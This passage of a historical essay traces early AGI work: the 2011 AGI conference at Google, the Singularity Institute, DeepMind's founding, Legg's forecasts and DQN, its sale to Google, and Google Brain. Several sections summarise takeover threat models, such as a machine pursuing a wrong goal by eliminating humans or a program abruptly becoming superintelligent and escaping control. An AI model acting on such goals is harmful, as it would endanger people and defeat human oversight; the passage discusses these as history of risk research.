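The second part of the workshop included two talks on social effects. J. Storrs Hall spoke on economics, and Hibbard, in *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*, worried about inequality. He argued that natural human beings are all roughly equal in intelligence, in the sense that anyone can learn anyone else's language. If people could buy larger artificial brains, the rich would become more intelligent, which would make them richer still, and the gap would keep growing. The most intelligent would eventually speak languages that others could never learn, which would shut most people out of social decisions. His argument assumes that extra intelligence stays expensive, but if its price fell as fast as that of computing, poorer people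 might catch up.

The main sessions also covered safety. The first paper in the proceedings, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, is about agents modelled on AIXI that can rewrite their own code. Researchers usually treat an agent as separate from its environment, though no real machine is. Orseau and Ring also let the environment read the agent's code, then posed a dilemma they called the Simpleton Gambit. A scientist you trust completely offers an operation that will make you happy for ever but "as intelligent as a stone". They asked whether agents that sought rewards, goals, accurate predictions or knowledge would accept.

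This was the kind of technical work on self-modifying machines that some members of Horvitz's panel had wanted in 2009, but it was still a minority interest. Judging by their titles, about five of the 54 papers in the proceedings were about an AGI's values or what it might do to itself. Two of those were posters, one by Daniel Dewey and one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute.

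### The larger conference up the road

AAAI opened its annual conference in San Francisco on 7 August, the day after the AGI conference ended. The dates were convenient for visitors. ASIM, a group interested in brain emulation, noted that a third conference, on neural networks, had just finished in the same area.

AAAI's 2011 meeting was much bigger than the AGI conference. ConfIDent's *AAAI 2011* (2023) records 975 submitted papers, of which reviewers accepted 242, or about 25 per cent. The AGI conference received 103 submissions and accepted 28 as full papers, or 27 per cent, and another 26 as short ones. It was therefore about as selective with full papers as AAAI was overall, though the similar rates don't show whether the submissions were equally good.

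According to AAAI, the keynote speaker at its San Francisco conference was David Ferrucci, who had led IBM's work on Watson, the program that beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* that February. Watson was an impressive system for one task, and much of the conference was similarly practical. The special tracks in the proceedings, *Twenty-Fifth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2011), included one on computational sustainability and one on AI and the web. Another track, on integrated intelligence, was closer to the cognitive architects' work, and researchers there could work on combining abilities in one system without calling it AGI.

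AAAI was the larger event, so it ran many sessions at once, while the AGI conferences put everyone in one room. Kühnberger and colleagues thought sharing a room encouraged discussion and let people learn about unfamiliar methods, in contrast to the "sometimes rather sparsely populated workshops" at large AI conferences.

AAAI, the larger and more prestigious group, had cooperated with the AGI conference series since 2008. In 2013 its president-elect, Tom Dietterich, who had sat on Horvitz's panel, gave a keynote at the AGI conference in Beijing. He described CALO, an electronic secretary that combined abilities such as managing email, scheduling and summarising meetings. This subject let him address an AGI audience without endorsing its boldest predictions.

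### The Singularity Institute and its Summits

Some of the community's other supporters were less helpful to its standing. Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, had helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000 to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI. He later came to believe that such a machine would be extremely dangerous unless its makers gave it the right goals, and the institute turned to that problem. It was outside the universities and depended on donors, including the investor Peter Thiel.

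From 2006 to 2012 the institute also ran the Singularity Summits, public conferences that began at Stanford with Kurzweil as a leading figure. The speakers included futurists, entrepreneurs and working scientists. Brooks, who was sceptical of the singularity, spoke in 2007, and Demis Hassabis spoke in 2010. Speakers did not necessarily believe in the singularity, but the conference's name associated them all with a prediction that many AI researchers found silly.

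The AGI conference was a peer-reviewed research meeting, and Springer, a major academic publisher, published its proceedings. Even so, many of the same people were involved. Dambrot (2011) lists Goertzel as an adviser to both the Singularity Institute and Singularity University, and as chairman of Humanity+, which promotes using technology to enhance human beings. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020) introduces him as a former director of research at the Singularity Institute. Another member of Humanity+ helped organise the 2011 conference, someone from Singularity University served with Norvig on its local committee, and Kurzweil's website sponsored two of its prizes.

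In 2010 Goertzel publicly rejected what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", that an AGI would almost certainly destroy humanity unless its designers had proved it friendly. Few outsiders would have followed that dispute, and a researcher who shared Horvitz's view of the singularity as a kind of religion could easily extend it to a conference with Kurzweil's prizes and speakers from the institute. The association probably made AGI look less respectable, although its effect is hard to separate from that of the older embarrassment over AI's broken promises. It also brought the subject money, an audience and people willing to work on safety when few academics would.

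### What hosting the conference proves

The most likely reason that Google hosted the conference is that Looks worked there. He had worked with Goertzel before joining the company, and part of OpenCog came from his doctoral research. He also spoke about the prospects for machine intelligence at an Oxford meeting. Bostrom's research centre, the Future of Humanity Institute, published the programme for that meeting. A second Google employee, Yoni Donner, sat on the AGI conference's programme committee.

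In September, Google's Tech Talks channel published 17 videos from the conference, including both parts of the workshop on the future of AGI. The LessWrong post *AGI-2011 conference videos* announced them. Google also lists the proceedings among its research publications. Neither the videos nor the listing shows that AGI was one of Google's goals, because the channel carried lectures by outsiders on many subjects, and the list covers work by Google's staff, including Looks, who was one of the proceedings' editors.

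Google's part in the conference suggests that AGI was not a forbidden topic there. Its director of research welcomed the delegates, and the company put the talks online under its own name. But this support required little from Google, and evidence that it was pursuing AGI would have to come from projects, hiring and budgets. No title in the conference programme refers to an AGI project at Google.

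Two members of the programme committee, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, were pursuing AGI at DeepMind, which they had founded in London the year before. The proceedings list both men under the Gatsby Unit, a neuroscience centre at University College London, and do not mention DeepMind.

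## A company founded to build AGI: DeepMind from 2010 to 2014

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Over the next three years their researchers wrote a program that learned to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen. In January 2014 the founders sold the company to Google, on condition that Google set up a board to oversee the ethics and safety of their work.

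Legg and Hassabis met in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London, according to TIME. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a video game designer before earning a doctorate in neuroscience. His childhood friend Suleyman had a background in political activism rather than research. Legg had written his thesis on machine superintelligence under Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, and had already said publicly that AGI was fairly near and might go badly.

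### Legg's forecasts

On 31 October 2009 Legg gave a talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) describes the final slide. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would be as fast as the supercomputers of 2009, researchers would have powerful deep learning algorithms, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from rewards. Many groups would then be building AGI modelled on the brain, and the most promising would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than a desktop. An almost human-level program might suddenly become superintelligent when someone moved it to such a machine. Legg expected that nobody would yet have a practical theory of how to make such a program friendly.

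Two months later Legg published dates and probabilities for AGI on his blog, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He thought computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back for much longer, so the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He was hopeful because neuroscience experiments suggested that the brain uses temporal difference learning, in which a learner corrects each prediction of future reward by comparing it with the prediction it makes a moment later. He took this as a hint that the same method could be part of a working AGI. The cortex was a harder problem, and he guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute for it within ten years, before neuroscientists could explain how the cortex works.

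Legg's most likely year for roughly human-level AGI was 2025. His average was later, 2028, because he thought a date in the 2030s quite possible, and he was 90 per cent confident it would come between 2018 and 2036. Carl Shulman, who later spoke at the AGI conference at Google, commented that this was very confident for a question on which other experts disagreed. Shulman mentioned Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, who knew both AI and neuroscience and strongly rejected the estimate. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right."

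In his 2011 interview with LessWrong, Legg gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050, provided that no global catastrophe halted progress. In 2009 he had given a 90 per cent chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036, but he now allowed a 10 per cent chance that it would not arrive by 2050. Legg says that he has kept the same forecast for decades. His median date has stayed about the same, but he was less confident in it in 2011 than in 2009.

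At the end of 2011 he added a forecast that was easier to check. He expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and the ability to solve simple problems that were new to it. By the end of 2019 researchers had built separate programs that learned versions of most of these abilities, but nobody had combined them in one system. Gato, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, came fairly close.

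Legg has since made his forecast for 2028 more exact. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he now gives even odds that a machine will by then handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which would also match exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that.

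### Hassabis's talk in San Francisco

Hassabis announced his own aim of building AGI on 14 August 2010, at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists his talk as "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI". According to an article on the website of SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, he began to say what he was going to talk about building, stalled, and then said "AGI". The writer thought he looked as if he had just realised he was stating his ambition out loud.

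Hassabis had already used the term openly two days earlier in an interview, The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010). He said he had decided in 2005 to move from the narrow AI in his games to AGI, and had studied neuroscience because it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint".

He wanted to find out which algorithms the brain uses and then write programs that did the same job in whatever way suited a computer, rather than copy the brain cell by cell. He thought projects that simulated neurons in detail, such as those at IBM and at a Swiss university, were at least 50 years from AGI. One unsolved problem was how to get from perception to abstract knowledge. A program could process an image, but no good algorithm existed for learning from images what a city is, or how heavy something is. Legg made a similar case that March in a seminar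 at Oxford, arguing that the brain's architecture offered useful design ideas for AGI (abstract in Oxford Martin School, *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?*, 2010).

The founders were open about their interest in AGI but kept quiet about DeepMind. The Kurzweil Library introduced Hassabis as a research fellow at University College London and did not mention the company. The LessWrong interviewer who introduced Legg the next year did not mention it either.

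### The first investors

Hassabis described his pitch to investors in a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026). The business plan was "step one, solve intelligence, step two, use it to solve everything else". "Solve intelligence" meant building AGI, and "everything else" meant mainly the big questions in science and medicine. He remembers that Britain had few venture capitalists and that the ones he met were quite confused. The plan did not mention a product, which may explain their confusion.

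DeepMind's first money came from America, as Sebastian Mallaby recounts in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), his history of the company. Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, published by his employer, the Council on Foreign Relations. The book is therefore a good source for Hassabis's reasons as he now remembers them, but a less certain one for his rivals' motives.

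According to Mallaby, as retold in the newsletter Millicosm's *Book Review*, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel. Thiel had already donated to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, became DeepMind's first important backer.

Thiel liked the company partly because it was a contrarian bet, according to a *Book review* of Mallaby's book on LessWrong. He was less keen on its location. Another *Book Review*, in a newsletter about AI books, says he compared investing in British AI to investing in Cambodia. Hassabis thought London was an advantage because DeepMind could hire Europe's best researchers with little competition.

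By late 2012 Thiel had decided not to invest more, because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The LessWrong reviewer finds "too mainstream" bizarre for 2012. It was early to call DeepMind that, but the ImageNet result came out that autumn, and an investor who looks for ideas that others reject might well have noticed that this one was gaining support.

### Jaan Tallinn's reasons

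Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had made a fortune as a founding engineer of Skype, invested in DeepMind's second and third funding rounds because he was afraid of AGI. He ended up with about 1 per cent of the company and was also a director, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn*. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), he said he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care".

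That explanation came long afterwards, but a record from 2011 shows that his fear was real. In May and June of that year he debated AGI with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, first by phone and then by email. They published the exchange as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn put the chance of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits, and saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AGI would arrive within twenty years. He reasoned that human intelligence had already transformed the planet, so a machine as far above people as people are above insects would transform it again. He thought nobody could reverse the change if it happened too fast for anyone to react.

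Karnofsky doubted that anyone could do useful safety work so early. He expected the first AGI to resemble Google Maps. A user would state a goal, and the program would predict the results of possible actions and report the best plan for a person to carry out. He also thought that by the time AGI was close, people with better narrow AI could quickly redo the Singularity Institute's research, making the earlier work pointless.

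Tallinn replied that it would be trivial to attach a second program that acted on the first one's advice, and that competition would push developers to let the machine improve its own code. Karnofsky's picture also required several things to be true at once, and Tallinn put the chance of that at less than 10 per cent. The two did not reach agreement. Karnofsky's doubts were mainly about abstract research done far in advance, and they apply less to investing in a company that might build AGI. Tallinn told Karnofsky that he looked to neuroscientists and AGI startups for discoveries that might overtake the Singularity Institute's work. DeepMind fitted both descriptions, though he did not name it.

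### What Legg thought could go wrong

Legg was as worried as his investor. In the LessWrong interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. The interviewer asked how likely it was that badly done AI would cause human extinction. Legg thought people would probably die out eventually, but for extinction within about a year of human-level AI he said, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He added that he did not think anybody had a good estimate. The question was only about badly done AI, so his answer is not an estimate of the overall risk.

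He was not sure that an intelligence explosion would happen. He expected the people who understood the first human-level machine to scale it up well beyond that level, after which it would probably start to improve itself. This self-improvement might be very fast, or it might be impossible because each gain in intelligence could require far more computing power than the last.

The interviewer also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI. Legg called this a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level machine would work, and he thought that without a concrete understanding of AGI, an abstract analysis of its safety would be "very shaky". One reader objected that researchers can study possible designs and check that they are safe without building them. The objection is reasonable,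 but it assumes that theorists can roughly guess the eventual design. Legg's answer was convenient for someone who had just started an AGI company, though he had been working on the theory of such machines for years.

He wanted more people to be aware of the risk, but he was uneasy about what they would do with the knowledge. By the time mainstream researchers began to worry, he said, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. He expected serious study of AGI's dangers to remain fringe until people believed that AGI could come within their lifetimes.

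Legg told TIME in 2023 that he would often talk to people applying to work at DeepMind about how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it posed. Many people found such talk "completely bonkers", and he wanted to see how applicants reacted and whether they were comfortable thinking beyond the state of the art. This is his own recollection, but it is consistent with a 2009 blog post in which he wrote that most of the AGI researchers he knew left the term out of their papers "for fear of being labelled a crank". Because Legg raised AGI with applicants, DeepMind's staff were a selected group, and their views are weak evidence of what the wider field thought.

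### Atari from the screen

In 2011, an interviewer asked Legg what milestone would indicate that human-level machines were within five years. Legg proposed a machine that could learn to play a very wide range of games from what it perceived and carry its understanding from one game to another.

DeepMind had begun with Atari games from the 1970s. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that games suited a learning program because they are self-contained, allow endless practice and have a clear measure of success. His researchers combined deep learning with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards.

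The program, called DQN, received only the pixels on the screen and the score, not the rules or the position of the ball. It shrank each frame to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels and combined the last four, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. A deep network used these frames to estimate a Q-value for each possible joystick move, which was the total reward the program would collect from then on if it made that move and played as well as possible afterwards. The program usually chose the move with the highest Q-value, but occasionally chose one at random in case it led to something better.

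At first the estimates were worthless, because the network's weights were random. The program improved them with a rule that is a form of temporal difference learning. Suppose that in situation s it makes move a, gains a reward r from the score, and ends up in situation s′. Its estimate for the first situation ought to satisfy

Q(s, a) = r + γ × (the highest Q-value in s′)

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a point that is 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of a point now. Backpropagation shifts the weights to narrow the gap between the two sides. The right-hand side is partly a guess as well, but r is a fact, and over millions of steps the information in it spreads back from the moment the score changed to the moves that led there.

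Successive pictures of a game are nearly identical, and a network that trains on them in order tends to learn the latest stretch of play and forget the rest. DQN therefore stored its past experience and trained on random samples of it.

The researchers started with Pong, in which each player hits a ball with a bat. Hassabis remembers that for months, perhaps two or six, the program jerked the bat about and lost every game 21–0. Because it never scored, it had little information about what to do differently. The founders were taking no salary, and the couple of million dollars they had was running out. Hassabis wondered whether they were ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, which might have been luck, and soon it was winning games.

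DeepMind published its results in December 2013. DQN had played seven games using the same network design and settings for each. It beat earlier learning programs at six of them and an expert human player at three, including Pong. The human was still far ahead in games such as Space Invaders, where a good player has to plan further in advance.

Hassabis's claim that almost no one had used reinforcement learning on anything but toy problems is a little unfair to his predecessors. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM combined reinforcement learning with a neural network to play backgammon at close to championship level. Legg had described another example in his Halloween talk: MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to Hutter's ideal agent, which had learned noughts and crosses and a simple version of Pac-Man. DQN's advance was to learn directly from the screen, without a human choosing which features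 of the game mattered.

DQN achieved only half of Legg's milestone, because the researchers had to train a new network for each game and skill at one did not help with the next. But DeepMind now had a working program as well as a plan, and even an investor who did not follow the argument for AGI could watch it learn a game from scratch to an expert level. The paper came out only weeks before the sale to Google, so Google probably relied more on what it had seen in private and on the quality of DeepMind's staff.

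### The sale to Google

According to the LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, Hassabis was not eager to join Google, but he disliked spending his time raising money, and Thiel had stopped investing. Facebook offered more than Google did, but Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down after talking to him, because Zuckerberg did not seem to see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing.

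Elon Musk, another investor in DeepMind, may have prompted Google's interest by boasting about his stake to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. In early 2014 Musk tried to buy DeepMind. Mallaby says little about why the founders refused him. The reviewer argues that they refused because Google could credibly promise enough computing power, while it was doubtful that Musk could raise the money without Thiel.

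Google's purchase of DeepMind became public in late January 2014. The press reported a price of $400 million or more, a large sum for a company with no products. Under the deal's unusual terms, DeepMind kept some independence and its London headquarters, and Google agreed to set up the ethics and safety board. Of the founders, Suleyman pushed hardest for the board. Hassabis later said that Google had also agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes.

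Neither company published the board's terms or the names of its members, so outsiders could not tell what powers it had. There is no public record of any decision by the board. Mallaby describes a 2015 meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, where Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans. Later that year both men backed a new rival, OpenAI. Hassabis felt that they had come as guests and then double-crossed him. Mallaby also reports that Musk was still bitter about his rejected bid.

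The founders cared enough about the risks to bargain over them instead of asking only for money. But they sold the company before they had a working system of oversight, and a board that included potential competitors was a poor way to get one. Hassabis had hoped that the best researchers would work on powerful AI as a single team, an idea that people sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project. Legg, by contrast, had argued in 2009 that relying on one centrally coordinated project was almost certain to fail. He preferred a parent organisation that would back several promising teams and work on safety in the background.

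### Supporters and sceptics

Researchers sent hundreds of papers to AAAI's 2011 conference, so Hassabis's recollection that almost nobody was working on AI in 2010 is wrong if taken literally. The Kurzweil Library's August 2010 interview with him mentions other talks on AGI at the same summit and rival projects to build artificial brains.

The recollection is more accurate if he meant companies founded to build AGI. Very few existed, though Vicarious, a Californian company with a similar ambition, also started in 2010. Tallinn, who was looking for research groups that took the safety of AGI seriously, told Karnofsky in 2011 that he knew of between two and five, depending on how he counted. He also said that Google "actually is working on AGI" and called Moshe Looks its lead AGI developer. He did not say how he knew, and may have been describing Looks's hopes more than a programme the company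 had approved.

A year after the sale, the founders gave a more balanced account in *General Purpose Learning Machines* (Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, 2015), an essay for the website Edge. They wrote that some researchers had been "cheering us on since the start of DeepMind" while others had been very sceptical. They thought a string of successes had improved the climate for ambitious research, and they declared the AI winter over. Their account is closer to the contemporary record than a story of two or three people pursuing an idea alone.

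The founders also tried to calm people down. Some observers had begun to predict that human-level AI might be very close, and the founders answered, "It's not." They also objected to the doomsday images in the press. Difficult technical problems remained, and they thought solving them would take "a generation of talented researchers", which would give the field time to deal with questions of safety and ethics.

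The essay was milder in tone than Legg had been in 2011, when he ranked AI above every other danger of the century. The founders now worked for Google, and the essay was written for the general public and did not use the term AGI. Its timetable is also hard to reconcile with Legg's. A generation usually means about 25 years, which would put human-level AI at around 2040, but Legg still gave it an even chance of arriving by 2028.

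## What was said inside Google before and during the first years of deep learning

From 2000 onwards, Google's founders said in public that the perfect search engine would be an artificial intelligence. The managers of the company's research talked mostly about search, translation and speech, and one of them joked about human-level AI. In 2011 a few engineers began building very large neural networks, and by 2014 several of Google's AI researchers expected human-level AI within thirty years. In their surviving statements, these people expressed very little worry about losing control of human-level AI.

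### The founders on AI and search

Larry Page grew up around AI, which his father taught at Michigan State University. In 2000, when Google was two years old, an interviewer asked Page where he saw himself in ten or twenty years. "Artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google," he replied, according to the transcript in the Academy of Achievement's *Larry Page*. He reasoned that because almost everything is on the web, a search engine that understood all of it and knew exactly what the user wanted could answer any question, and would obviously be intelligent. He said Google was "nowhere near" this but could get closer step by step. Fortune (2025) dates the interview to October 2000, before AI had become fashionable.

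He repeated the idea for years. In a speech at Stanford in May 2002, he said that Google would fulfil its mission only when its search engine was "AI-complete", a term computer scientists use for problems as hard as making a machine as intelligent as a person. At a Google conference in Europe in 2006, he said that the ultimate search engine would understand everything in the world (Battelle, 2006, *When You're Worth More Than Ten Billion…*).

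Sergey Brin, the other founder, talked more about improving people. In a 2004 interview with Playboy, reproduced in Rough Type's *The leap*, he said that ultimately "you want to have the entire world's knowledge connected directly to your mind." He told Newsweek the same year that people would be better off with all the world's information attached to their brains, or with an artificial brain smarter than their own. Of these ideas, only the smarter artificial brain would require anything like AGI.

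Page made his boldest statement in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in February 2007. Modha (2007) summarised it three days later in *Google and AI*. Page argued that a person's DNA compresses to about 600 megabytes, less than a modern operating system. Since that includes the instructions for building a brain, he reasoned, the brain's algorithms are "probably not that complicated". He concluded that AI would come more from a great deal of computation than from clever algorithms, and that it was closer than people thought.

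The genome's size does limit how much of the brain's design it can specify. But a short program can be very hard to find, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find this one. A brain also learns for years before it can do much, so an adult's abilities depend on far more information than the genome contains. Page's guess about computation has held up better than his argument for it, and the ImageNet result was early evidence for the guess.

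In the same lecture, Page said that people at Google were trying to build AI, and Carr's slightly different wording made this sound like company policy. Carr (2008), in *Is Google Making Us Stupid?*, wrote that Page had told scientists Google was "really trying to build artificial intelligence". In *Google Founder*, James Bowery's (2007) transcript of a video, Page says that "some people at Google" were really trying to do this, and that very few people were working on it. At a company with thousands of engineers, "some people" could mean a handful with a personal interest. Moshe Looks, who later brought the AGI conference to Google, joined the company that same year.

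Carr found the founders' ambition unsettling, though natural for two mathematically minded men with a lot of money. He objected that they treated intelligence as a mechanical process to break into steps, measure and optimise, and that this left little room for contemplation. He did not worry that anyone would lose control of the machine.

Google's products were more modest than the speeches. At the company's developer conference in 2009, Brin said that search was beginning to show "inherent smarts", according to TechRadar's *Sergey Brin*. His example was Google Squared, a service that collected facts from hundreds of web pages and arranged them in a table.

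### Brin's surprise

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2017, Brin admitted that he had not foreseen the advance of deep learning and "didn't pay attention to it at all" (Chainey, 2017, *Google co-founder Sergey Brin*). He had trained as a computer scientist in the 1990s, when, he said, "everybody knew that AI didn't work" because people had tried neural networks and failed. Deep learning surprised him "even though I was sitting right there"; he oversaw X, the secretive Google laboratory that had paid for the company's first work on it.

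Brin could have wanted AI for years while ignoring the research that brought it closer, so his admission is consistent with the founders' talk of AI as the goal of search. He had been taught as a student that neural networks were a dead end, and he apparently did not check again. His admission is a recollection, but it is more believable than a founder's claim to have known all along because it does not flatter him. It also suggests that the speeches of the 2000s are a poor guide to what Google was doing. If Brin was paying no attention to AI research, he can hardly have been directing a secret AGI project.

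### The managers of Google's research

Page's hopes did not determine how Google organised its research. In *Making a difference*, Norvig (2006) explained that Google Research did not fit the stereotype of a laboratory where a company hides its PhDs to keep them away from the engineers who do the real work. Google's engineers included many researchers with doctorates, and he cited the design of the company's file system as an example of their work. Researchers who work as engineers tend to choose problems that have to be solved for a product.

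Internal documents leaked to the press from the same year did include a plan to "create the world's top AI laboratory". eWeek reported that the plan appeared in a list of goals that also included getting rid of spam in 20 languages and promoting a package of free software. Three years later Alfred Spector, Google's vice-president for research, described the results of that research to audiences in Asia. The abstract of his talk gives translation, speech and vision as examples (Spector, 2009).

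Ben Goertzel, who had popularised the term AGI, heard rumours that Google had a secret AGI project, and in May 2007 he gave a talk on AGI at the company. *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* (Goertzel, 2007) paraphrases the introduction given by Peter Norvig, the director of research. Norvig said that Page had heard a lot about strong AI and had asked whether Google should be doing something in that direction. Norvig then altered the company's planning software to accept dates further in the future and entered "human-level intelligence" for 2030, and within an hour somebody had added an item for the Macintosh version, due 90 days later.

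Goertzel wrote this down from memory within days. It was a joke, so the date is not a forecast, and Norvig may have invented Page's question too. But an audience that was trying to build such a machine would not have found the joke funny. Norvig also told Goertzel that he saw himself as making useful tools, which would help future AGI researchers, like everyone else, work faster.

Goertzel concluded that Google was making no serious effort at AGI. He wrote that the company hired people for their programming and approached AI through huge quantities of data, whereas he thought AGI was a deep conceptual problem. He had his own AGI company and theory to defend, and deep learning has since shown that code and data can go further than he expected. His prediction that Google would "buy it rather than build it" if it ever got an AGI held up better, as Google bought DeepMind less than seven years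 later.

### Norvig's textbook and public remarks

Norvig took the dangers of AI more seriously in print. The third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, his textbook with Stuart Russell of Berkeley, is dated 2010 and has a section on the ethics and risks of developing AI. The section takes up about six of the book's more than 1,100 pages and covers six possible harms. People might lose their jobs, have too much or too little leisure, or lose their sense of being unique. Someone might use AI for bad ends, or nobody might be accountable for what it did. The last harm, that the success of AI might mean the end of the human race, gets the longest discussion.

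The textbook describes three ways in which a machine could do great harm without anyone intending it. It could misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that is not happening. It could have the wrong goal. A machine told to minimise human suffering might work out that the surest way is to have no humans, since people always find some way to suffer. Or its behaviour could drift away from what its designers wanted as it learns. The textbook then discusses Good's intelligence explosion and Yudkowsky's proposal that designers should make a machine friendly from the start.

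Russell and Norvig also give a reason for doubt. Other technologies have improved quickly for a time and then levelled off, and they think high technology has too short a history to extrapolate centuries ahead. This is a fuller argument than Horvitz and Selman gave in 2009 for why the experts were comfortable. Students who read as far as chapter 26 would have found loss of control treated as a technical problem, with references. The book doesn't show how much of the passage Norvig wrote, and it was Russell who later became known for warning about the problem.

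In public, Norvig usually talked about nearer-term subjects. On 5 November 2011, three months after welcoming the AGI conference to Google, he spoke with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft for 78 minutes at the Computer History Museum, near Google's headquarters. The subjects listed in the museum's *The challenge and promise of artificial intelligence* (2011) include machine learning, speech recognition, self-driving cars and IBM's Watson, but not general intelligence. The conversation was part of a science festival, so the list may only reflect what the organisers thought would attract an audience.

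In 2013 The Atlantic profiled Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University who had spent decades trying to understand how people think, largely by studying analogy. Norvig told the magazine that Hofstadter was "tackling a really hard problem", and added, "I guess I wanted to do an easier problem." He did not call the hard problem impossible or silly, but he thought he could get further with the easier one, and Google had good commercial reasons to agree.

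### The start of Google Brain

Early in 2011 Jeff Dean, one of Google's most admired engineers, ran into Andrew Ng in a company kitchen (Lewis-Kraus 2016, *The Great A.I. Awakening*). Ng, a Stanford professor who had sat on Horvitz's panel, was now a consultant at Google. He told Dean about Project Marvin, a small experimental neural network project he had helped set up with money from X. Dean had worked on neural networks as an undergraduate in 1990, and he began to give the project the fifth of his time that Google let employees spend outside their main job. Greg Corrado, a colleague trained in neuroscience, and Ng's student Quoc Le joined them. The engineers soon called the project Google Brain.

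The original name honoured Marvin Minsky, one of the four men who proposed the Dartmouth workshop. It was an odd choice, because a book he co-wrote in 1969 on the limits of simple neural networks had helped put people off them.

The team's first famous experiment tested whether a network could learn to recognise objects from unlabelled pictures. The researchers took 10 million stills from YouTube videos and trained a network with about a billion adjustable connections on 16,000 processor cores for three days. The network had to compress each picture and then rebuild it, which it did better by finding recurring patterns. The researchers then looked for units in the network that responded to particular things. The best unit for human faces could tell whether a picture contained a face about 82 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for always guessing that there was no face. Another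 unit responded to cats, which made the experiment famous.

When Dean and Ng announced this result on Google's blog in June 2012, they said they wanted to make everyday tools work better and were already applying the method to speech recognition and language. Ng also had a larger hope. He told Wired in 2013 that he had been drawn to the theory that much of human intelligence comes from a single learning algorithm, and that it made him feel some progress on a small part of "the AI dream", the field's original goal, might be possible within his lifetime. He left for the Chinese company Baidu in 2014 and later compared worrying about hostile AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

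Lewis-Kraus describes a bolder aim. He writes that Google Brain was founded on the principle that networks which learn by trial and error, as toddlers do, might develop "something like human flexibility". He was writing in 2016, after the method had succeeded, so the 2012 blog post is better evidence of what the team was willing to promise at the start. The two accounts are compatible, since a learning method that works on pictures, speech and text is both useful for products and more general than anything Google had used before.

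### Ray Kurzweil joins the company

In December 2012 Google hired Ray Kurzweil as a director of engineering. Kurzweil, whom the AAAI panel had cited as an example of utopian hopes about AI, had predicted that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. He had just written a book on how the brain works and wanted to start a company based on its ideas. By his account, Page persuaded him to do the work at Google instead, where he would have the computers and data he needed.

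Kurzweil's job at Google was to help computers understand natural language, which was useful for search and did not require anyone to believe in the singularity. Google also hired him for his record as an inventor, which included early machines for reading printed text aloud. His appointment therefore shows that Page did not mind an association many academic researchers would have avoided, but not that Google had adopted Kurzweil's forecasts. Google had already helped to fund Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded.

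### Hofstadter's talk to Google's researchers

In May 2014, a few months after Google bought DeepMind and agreed to set up an ethics board, about 20 Google AI engineers met Douglas Hofstadter at the company's headquarters. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who had recently left Microsoft to help lead Google's work on machine intelligence, organised the meeting. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and former doctoral student of Hofstadter's, attended and describes the meeting in the prologue of her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. Her quotations come from a later interview with Hofstadter, and she says they accurately capture the content and tone of what he told the engineers.

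The engineers introduced themselves, and several said that Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had led them into AI. Hofstadter then stood up and told them, "I am terrified. Terrified."

He had always believed that AI was possible in principle, because a brain is a physical object that obeys physical laws. He thought philosophers who denied that a computer could simulate one were mistaken. But for most of his career human-level AI seemed so distant that he did not worry about it, even for his children's sake, until two developments changed his mind.

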